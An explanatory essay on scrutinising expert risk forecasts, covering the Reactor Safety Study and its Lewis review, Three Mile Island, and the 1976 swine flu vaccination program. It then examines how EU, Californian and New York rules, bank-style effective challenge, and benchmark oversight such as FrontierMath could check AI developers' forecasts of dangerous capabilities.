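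An event tree starts with one failure and traces what could happen next, while a fault tree starts with a failed system and traces the possible causes. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks in one reactor in 1,000 each year (an invented figure). The event tree branches according to whether the emergency cooling works and, if it doesn't, whether the surrounding building contains the radioactivity.

Engineers use a fault tree to estimate how often the emergency cooling fails. Say it has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both run on the same power supply. The cooling fails if the power fails or if both pumps break down. If the power fails one time in 1,000 and each pump independently breaks down one time in 100, then:

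chance that the cooling fails ≈ 1/1,000 + (1/100 × 1/100) = 0.0011

The chance of a broken pipe followed by a cooling failure is 0.001 × 0.0011, or about one in 900,000 per reactor per year. If the building fails in a tenth of these accidents, the chance of a release is about one in 9 million. The engineers can calculate this without having seen such an accident, because pipes, pumps and power supplies fail often enough for them to count the failures.

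In this example, the shared power supply causes 10 of every 11 cooling failures. Engineers call these common-cause failures. An engineer who forgot about the shared supply would estimate the chance of a cooling failure at one in 10,000, which is 11 times too low. Roy Meadow made a similar mistake in the Sally Clark trial when he assumed that two deaths in one family were independent.

### The comparison with meteors

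Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The country expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt among them was about one in 200 each year, or 14% over 30 years.

The team expected most core melts to kill nobody. It put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year across all 100 reactors. According to the study's 12-page executive summary, a meteor was equally likely to strike a populated area and kill that many.

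The reactor figure included only deaths within about a year of the accident. The team disclosed this in a footnote, explaining that it had no data on the long-term effects of the other disasters in its charts. But a table of later illnesses in the summary shows that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the chance in the meteor comparison. Not every cancer is fatal, and the yearly number would fall over time, but the eventual death toll could easily pass 1,000. A reader could have discovered this by asking which deaths the comparison counted.

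### What the Lewis group found

Critics soon attacked the study, among them the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). In July 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, deliberately including past critics and defenders of the study. Judge Pointer's selectors, by contrast, had kept anyone with a public position off the breast implant panel.

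In September 1978, the group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed fault trees and event trees and urged the regulator to use them more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use these methods to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. The largest commercial reactors had run for a combined 300 years or so without a melt, which rules out only risks above about 1% per reactor per year at the usual 95% confidence level, a limit 200 times the study's estimate.

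Rasmussen's team had said that its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the true chance of a core melt could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the study's error ranges were in general "greatly understated", but they could not say by how much. They also couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions and didn't know which was larger. Rasmussen's team had given plant workers too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as workers had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this made the risk look too high. It had also treated common-cause failures inadequately, which may have made the risk look too low. When an interviewer for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right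 even though nobody could measure whether they were, he said that was "exactly right".

One of the worst calculations concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team had to estimate the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail, knowing that a single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance for all three is one in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, the chance is one in a million. The team treated these two figures as lower and upper limits and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in 2 million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

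The team had also studied only two reactors in detail, then applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump shutoff that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely, but many other reactors lacked it. The full report was nearly a foot thick, and outside experts struggled to follow its calculations from beginning to end.

The public and policymakers mostly read the executive summary. Lewis and colleagues called it a poor description of the report and criticized its "generally soothing tone". They said it did not convey the full consequences of an accident or sufficiently emphasize the uncertainty. The factor of five, for example, appeared in notes under the graphs but not beside the one-in-20,000 estimate.

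The nuclear industry disputed some of this. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, said its own reviews in 1975 had already found most of the same problems. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average estimate of risk was probably 12 times too high. But it also found the error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13, so even this defense of reactor safety supported Lewis's main criticism. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) cites an EPRI report's milder conclusion that the ranges were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so.

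In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, but it kept the method. It also recounted the group's complaint that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government safety expert named Hanauer had asked before the work began whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how".

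### Three Mile Island

About ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down after losing part of its normal water supply. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactivity, and nobody died of radiation soon afterward.

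The accident at Three Mile Island supported one of the study's most useful findings. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, human error and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down all contributed substantially to the overall risk, and all three played a part in the accident. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. A regulator could have distrusted every probability in the study and still used it to decide which accidents deserved more attention.

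The accident was also evidence that the study's core-melt estimate was too low, though a single event can't show by how much. If the chance was one in 20,000 per reactor per year, there was only a 1.5% chance of a melt in 300 reactor-years. At one in 4,000, the top of the study's range, the chance was about 7%. The reactor came from a different manufacturer than the two reactors the team had analyzed, so the estimate may have been more accurate for some designs than for others.

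Because nobody died of radiation soon after the Three Mile Island accident, it was consistent with the team's view that most core melts would cause few or no early deaths. The summary also listed the likely property damage as under $1 million, but according to a note under the table, this excluded damage to the plant itself. The cleanup cost about $1 billion.

In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft successor study covering five plants, and this time it ordered a peer review of the draft.

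### Fort Dix and a probability of "unknown"

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, developed respiratory illnesses. One refused to go to the hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in him and three others. Blood tests later suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, so it could evidently spread between people. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had probably never been exposed to it. But by March investigators had found no human outbreak anywhere else.

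*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next. Joseph Califano, a lawyer who became health secretary in 1977, had asked Neustadt and Fineberg for lessons from the episode. He wrote in the introduction that he had known so little that it was "difficult even to determine the questions to ask".

The CDC's outside advisers met on March 10. Most of them privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting because they considered such numbers personal judgments and not science. Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo to persuade the government to act. In it he called the situation "go or no go" and offered four options. Neustadt and Fineberg think he framed three of them to be rejected. Sencer recommended the fourth, a $134 million program to make enough vaccine for everyone and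 vaccinate 213 million people in three months.

David Mathews, the health secretary at the time, asked an official how probable a pandemic was and was told, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean the probability was above zero, which he thought left the government no choice. If a pandemic came, he could not tell voters that he had declined to spend the money because the chance was only 2% or 5%. He wrote to the budget director the same day.

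| Source | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the advisers, privately | March 10 | 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| Sencer's memo | March 13 | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, with the death toll from 1918 |
| Mathews's note | March 15 | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |

The swine flu forecast became much more alarming in five days without any new evidence. To repeat 1918, the virus would have had to spread widely and also be extremely severe. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have had the same figure in mind for the chance of each. The chance of a repeat was one in 2,500 if both figures were 2%, but one in 25 if both were 20%. Dario Amodei's answer about AI going "really, really badly" also became more alarming when a later paper cited it as a probability of human extinction.

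President Gerald Ford tried to find out whether the experts disagreed. On March 24 he gathered a group of them at the White House and asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed. Every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none. He then offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts and waited in the Oval Office, but nobody came. Many of the experts thought the meeting was staged and the decision already made. One later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real. Meanwhile, CBS journalists had phoned people inside the CDC who would speak anonymously, and one called the vaccination plan "a crazy program". Ford might have learned more by asking for confidential written answers before the meeting.

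### Forty million vaccinations

By July nobody had found another case of swine flu anywhere in the world for about six months, and insurers were refusing to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the chance was falling week by week, but Neustadt and Fineberg observe that a probability described only as "unknown" could not be revised downward. Ford went ahead, and in August Congress made the government responsible for handling injury claims.

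Vaccinations began on October 1. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccinations. A CDC official then explained that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some would inevitably die just after a vaccination. The CDC had expected such coincidences but had not publicized this base rate beforehand, partly because it feared discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

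More than 40 million people had received shots by mid-December, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Investigators had found only one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. In November, a Minnesota doctor had reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Denton Peterson, who managed the state's vaccinations, called the CDC, which showed no interest in a single case. He searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu shots. More cases followed, and a survey in 11 states suggested that vaccination raised the risk. The government suspended the program on December 16.

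The first estimates suggested that vaccinated people were 11 times as likely to develop the syndrome. That implies, by the formula from the Bendectin case, a 91% chance that the vaccine caused any given case in a vaccinated person. The risk to each person was still small, at about one in 105,000 for the syndrome and one in 2 million for death. Among 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

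### Alexander's question

At the March 10 meeting, Russell Alexander, an adviser and public health professor at the University of Washington, asked at what point the program would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. He wanted that point defined in terms of both the preparations and the spread of the disease. His question could have changed the program, but according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered it. Neustadt and Fineberg turned it into a general question for any forecaster or planner: what new evidence would change your plan, by when, and what would you do instead?

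Answering that question would have meant separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and had to order them within about two weeks to have enough vaccine by winter. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Nobody could give it to the public before summer, so the government had months to watch for new cases before deciding whether to use it. Sencer's memo combined the two decisions and applied the egg deadline to both.

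Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine and prepared the clinics, but begun vaccination only after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a specified size. He could also have set a date, say October 1, after which the vaccine would stay in storage if the trigger had not occurred. Cooper would then have had to tell Ford in July that there had been no second outbreak, so vaccination was not yet due to begin.

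The question is especially useful with experts who won't give a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg think explicit probabilities are probably better, because people who give different numbers have to explain why. But many doctors found it unprofessional to put numbers on their judgments. Some later did so anonymously for an academic study. An expert who refuses to choose between 2% and 20% may still be willing to say that three more outbreaks by August would be alarming. Somebody also has to insist on an answer. When Califano's own advisers met in January 1978, they had a list of specific questions in front of them, but nobody made them go through it one by one.

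### The case for the officials

Sencer and his colleagues had a strong defense, because the egg deadline was real and none of the advisers thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. *Managing and reducing uncertainty in an emerging influenza pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009), written during a later swine flu outbreak, described the same difficulty for governments, which must decide on early action while the threat still looks modest.

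Sencer's staff had considered a stockpile and rejected it. The vaccine takes two weeks to protect people, while flu makes them ill within days, and air travelers could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. The program's actual pace partly supports this argument. Clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people in one of the busiest weeks. At that rate, reaching 200 million would take 31 weeks. Leading sceptics of the program said they could have planned and finished the vaccinations in two months if swine flu had reappeared. They may be right that a visible threat would have brought people in faster, but nobody tested this. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking a military logistics officer how to vaccinate the country in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up on his suggestion.

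A rough calculation shows why it mattered how quickly a stockpile could be used. At the rate estimated later, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 100 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome. Suppose a repeat of 1918 would kill a million people, vaccinating everyone in advance would save them all, and a stockpile would save 80% of them. If the pandemic came, vaccinating in advance would then save 200,000 more lives than the stockpile. Counting only deaths, it would be worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above 100/200,000, or one in 2,000. The advisers' private figures imply a chance between one in 2,500, just below that threshold, and one in 25, far above it. If a stockpile could save only half of the victims, the threshold would fall to one in 5,000, and vaccinating in advance would be worthwhile across the whole range.

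The officials may therefore have made a reasonable choice in March, when they also had no estimate of the syndrome's risk. Their choice is harder to defend in October, when the chance of a pandemic had probably fallen a long way. They had never stated a probability that they could revise.

### What a long review and a few questions can each find

An official without technical training would not have found the control-rod calculation in a report a foot thick, or known why a geometric mean was a poor choice there. Finding the flaw took specialists with time and access to the people who had done the work. Yet after a year, the specialists still could not say whether reactors were more or less dangerous than Rasmussen's team had estimated. Their review was most useful as guidance on how to use the study, because it showed that the ranking of accidents was more trustworthy than the probabilities.

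Plain questions work best for finding out what a number refers to and which decision it supports. Anyone could have asked Rasmussen how many reactors his team had analyzed, or asked Sencer whether the egg deadline applied to vaccinating people. A question about known side effects might have led the CDC to the earlier reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, since Peterson found them by searching the literature. But those reports could not have shown how often the syndrome would occur, and plain questions could not have established whether the chance of a pandemic was nearer 2% or 20%.

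The questions take hours and a technical review takes months, so it makes sense to ask the questions first and use the answers to decide what the specialists should examine. In the invented blackout example, the ministry could ask the consultants what result in next year's hacking exercises would make them lower their 30% figure. It could also list the deadline for each decision separately. If spare transformers take two years to arrive, the ministry may have to order them now, but the €20 million security rule can wait for more evidence. Before any minister reads the consultants' summary, someone who didn't write it should check each figure against the full report to make sure it still refers to the same event and appears with its range.

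## What AI regulators can now require from developers

The reviewers of the reactor study and the swine flu program could question the people who made those forecasts. Outsiders reviewing an AI forecast have a harder job, because much of the best evidence about the next models belongs to the companies building them. The European Union now asks those companies to forecast their own progress and explain their reasoning. American states have so far asked mainly how developers assess the models they already have.

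### Europe's forecast duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires each company that signs to write a framework for managing these risks. The framework sorts models into risk tiers, mainly by what they can do.

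For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it "reasonably" foresees having a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

The duty therefore covers part of the method as well as the conclusion. But it doesn't mention the underlying data, the calculations, a back-test or the company's earlier forecasts. A company might try to comply by writing one paragraph that says it extrapolated from recent test scores, expects the trend to continue and could be wrong.

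A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. It must then send the unredacted framework within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, so officials may have only about a week to read it before the release. The company must reassess the framework at least once a year, and log what it changes and why. Companies have to publish summaries for the public only under limited conditions, according to the Georgetown University research center CSET (2025).

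### Checking a developer's forecast

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's public summary for the EU and its framework under Californian law. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model, but gives no dates for reaching any of them. The version the AI Office receives may contain dates, but the public hasn't seen it and so can't check them. The summary sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections, so there is no tier to forecast a date for.

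METR (2025) has written a template that shows what a fuller answer could look like. It has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a stated number of months, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and for the justification, assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose that a developer's best model is in the second of OpenAI's three cyber tiers and that it fills in the form like this (the numbers are invented):

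| Blank in the template | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of passing the current tier within 12 months | 30% |
| 10th percentile | 5 months |
| 50th percentile | 20 months |
| 90th percentile | 48 months |

The forecast is about the developer's own ability to build a certain model, not about an attack or the world's first such model, which a rival might build earlier. The Code's wording, "have a model", seems to include models that the company never releases, but an official should confirm that the company reads it the same way.

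An official can check the numbers against one another without knowing anything about AI. The developer estimates a 10% chance of passing the tier within 5 months and a 50% chance within 20 months, so 30% within 12 months is plausible. An entry of 60% within 12 months would contradict the 50% estimate, because the chance of passing the tier can't be lower over a longer period.

The method has the usual weaknesses of capability trends, and it also depends on when the developer decides to train its next model. If the forecast assumes a large training run in the spring and the company postpones it, the forecast may fail even though the reasoning was sound. The Code allows for information about a company's future plans to change. The developer could address this by separately estimating the chance that the run goes ahead on time and the chance of passing the tier if it does.

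The resolution criteria are the weakest part. A model can reach OpenAI's third cyber tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but the framework doesn't define "many". OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached a tier through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is sensible as a safety policy, but it means whether and when the forecast comes true depends on the company's caution as well as the model's ability.

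The template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), contains a tier that would be much easier to assess. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time at hacking problems that would take a median expert eight hours. Two people with the same test results could probably agree on whether a model had reached it. The tier is more precise, but solving hacking problems is further from real damage than what OpenAI describes.

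Developers often define tiers vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. According to the study, without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a weakened commitment. OpenAI has promised to publish such a log within 30 days of any material update. This log will be necessary because OpenAI says that most of its loss-of-control tiers may "evolve substantially". If a tier changes, the AI Office should still score earlier forecasts against the old definition.

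Scoring could begin fairly soon, because the earliest 10th-percentile dates may be only months away. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. If ten companies each made three forecasts, about three of the 30 should come true before their 10th-percentile dates. If nine did, the companies would probably be predicting dangerous abilities too late. The evidence would be weaker than 30 independent results, because one research advance could push several companies over a tier at once.

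### What the AI Office can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Refusing an information request is punishable on its own (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

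The power to demand information matters most for forecasts. The Act lets the AI Office ask for what it needs to assess compliance, which could plausibly include the data and calculations that the Code leaves out. A thin justification could then prompt further inquiry. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies a first tool of choice, and says the office may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not enough.

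Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it has no duty to forecast under the Code, though the Act still applies to it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that companies outside the Code can expect more information requests. The AI Office could use one to ask Meta for the same estimate.

The AI Office also needs staff to read developers' answers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that the office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. When the Code came out, its lead drafters worried that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit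 of technical specialists. Such a unit would be well placed to compare companies' forecasts with one another and with what happened. At their July 2026 meeting, the AI Office and the companies discussed monitoring models after release and what a developer may do when a competitor releases something unsafe, but the summary in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) doesn't mention the forecasts.

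### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models must publish a framework explaining how they set danger thresholds, assess models against them and use outside evaluators. They must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the law ensures that companies can't quietly abandon such practices.

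This gives the public some information about how a developer judges its existing models, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to say when it expects to reach the next threshold. A company that privately expected a dangerous ability within six months wouldn't have to mention it in its framework. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. That summary would include a forecast only if the assessment did. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a reasonable, honest forecast that turns out wrong doesn't violate it.

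New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by then. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see the data behind a company's forecasts as well as what its finished models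 can do now.

| Rule | Must developers forecast dangerous abilities? | What it reveals about the method | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, for risks with tiers | Justification, assumptions and uncertainties | AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| EU information request | Only if the AI Office asks | Possibly data and calculations | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No | How the developer assesses its models | The public, with redactions |
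| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much the same as in California | The public and a state office |

### Effective challenge in banks

The New York department that will oversee AI developers also supervises banks, which have more experience with this problem. Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose, and low estimates let them take more risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". Under that guidance, people who did not build a model examine it, normally before the bank relies on it. They need enough competence to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough influence to get the model changed. They check whether the model's design makes sense and compare the model's predictions with outcomes.

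In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's investment office wanted to replace a model that showed it exceeding its risk limit. The bank's model reviewers approved a new model, which cut the estimated risk roughly in half. The bank's own task force later found that staff ran the new model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake halved the apparent volatility.

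The investment office lost about $6 billion that year. According to the task force, the office had pressed the reviewers to finish quickly, which may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers knew enough about finance to worry about copying and pasting, but they needed the authority to say no to the office.

In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank calculated that a change in interest rates could reduce its economic value (its assets minus its debts) by more than its own limits allowed. Managers then changed an assumption in the model so that customers were expected to leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which lowered the estimated loss. After the bank collapsed in 2023, a Federal Reserve review found that the new assumption was poorly supported and made the risk look smaller without reducing it. An AI developer could similarly make its risk look smaller by raising the threshold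 for its next tier just before it had to forecast reaching that tier.

These two failures can't show how often effective challenge works, because a bad model that reviewers stop rarely becomes news. Banks can also test their predictions more often than AI developers can. A bank that predicts its possible loss each trading day gets about 250 results a year to compare with its predictions, while a developer with three yearly forecasts might wait several years for a single result.

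Those who review AI developers' work seldom have competence, independence and power over the developers all at once. When METR assessed Anthropic's research progress, it had competence and some independence, but no power to make Anthropic change its plans. The AI Office has that kind of power, but few specialists to use it.

### Developers as forecasters of their own products

A developer that forecasts its own progress has reasons to predict dates that are too early or too late. An early date for powerful AI may impress investors, while a late date for a dangerous ability may let the developer postpone expensive safeguards. An official can compare the dates the company gives the AI Office with those its executives give investors. The dates may differ legitimately, since a model can be profitable without being dangerous, but the company should be able to explain the difference.

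Developers also pay for some of the tests that forecasters rely on. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open.

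The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems and different versions of the model, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But a forecaster who had drawn a trend through the 25% could not have known how much of the jump came from these choices. Epoch AI responded partly by setting aside 50 problems whose solutions it would not give OpenAI, which lets others check for a suspicious gap between the scores on those problems and on the rest.

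Excluding developers from forecasting would remove this conflict, but it would also remove a lot of evidence. Sarma and colleagues think that how much AI speeds up AI research is the most relevant early sign of sudden progress, and that developers are best placed to measure it. Outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs, so their estimates would be much less reliable. The forecasts can still be independent if developers supply the measurements and somebody else makes the predictions.

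### Checking what companies keep secret

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A forecast can reveal when a company plans to train its next model, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. Other reasons mainly serve the company. Sarma and colleagues expect individual developers to be reluctant to share measurements of automated research because of competition and possible regulatory or reputational trouble. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, to the extent that the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version for five years.

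The simplest solution is for the regulator to see everything and keep it confidential, as the Code provides. This protects the company, but outside critics then can't find mistakes the way they did in the *AI 2027* model. A regulator could also send in independent reviewers who publish their conclusions without the data. Their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that US law should provide for licensed evaluators, and a license would help more if the regulator assigned the evaluator than if the developer chose its own.

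Banks sometimes face the same obstacle when they buy a model from a company that won't reveal its code. The 2011 guidance directed them to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models. The AI Office could likewise ask a developer to rerun its forecast with a slower trend or a later training date and report only the results.

Developers could also combine their forecasts so that nobody learns any one company's plans. The Code allows companies to use such aggregates, but an average may not show what a regulator most needs to know, which is how likely it is that at least one developer will pass a dangerous threshold. Suppose that five developers each have a 20% chance of passing it within a year, so the average is also 20%. The chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if their chances are independent, but only 20% if they would all pass it together or not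 at all. A joint forecast should therefore estimate when the first developer will pass the threshold, and the developers would have to agree on a common threshold first.

A regulator could also keep each forecast sealed until the date it covers has passed, then publish it alongside the result. By then most of the company's plans would be out of date, so rivals would gain little from reading them. The public would have to wait, but it would learn which developers had been right about their own models.
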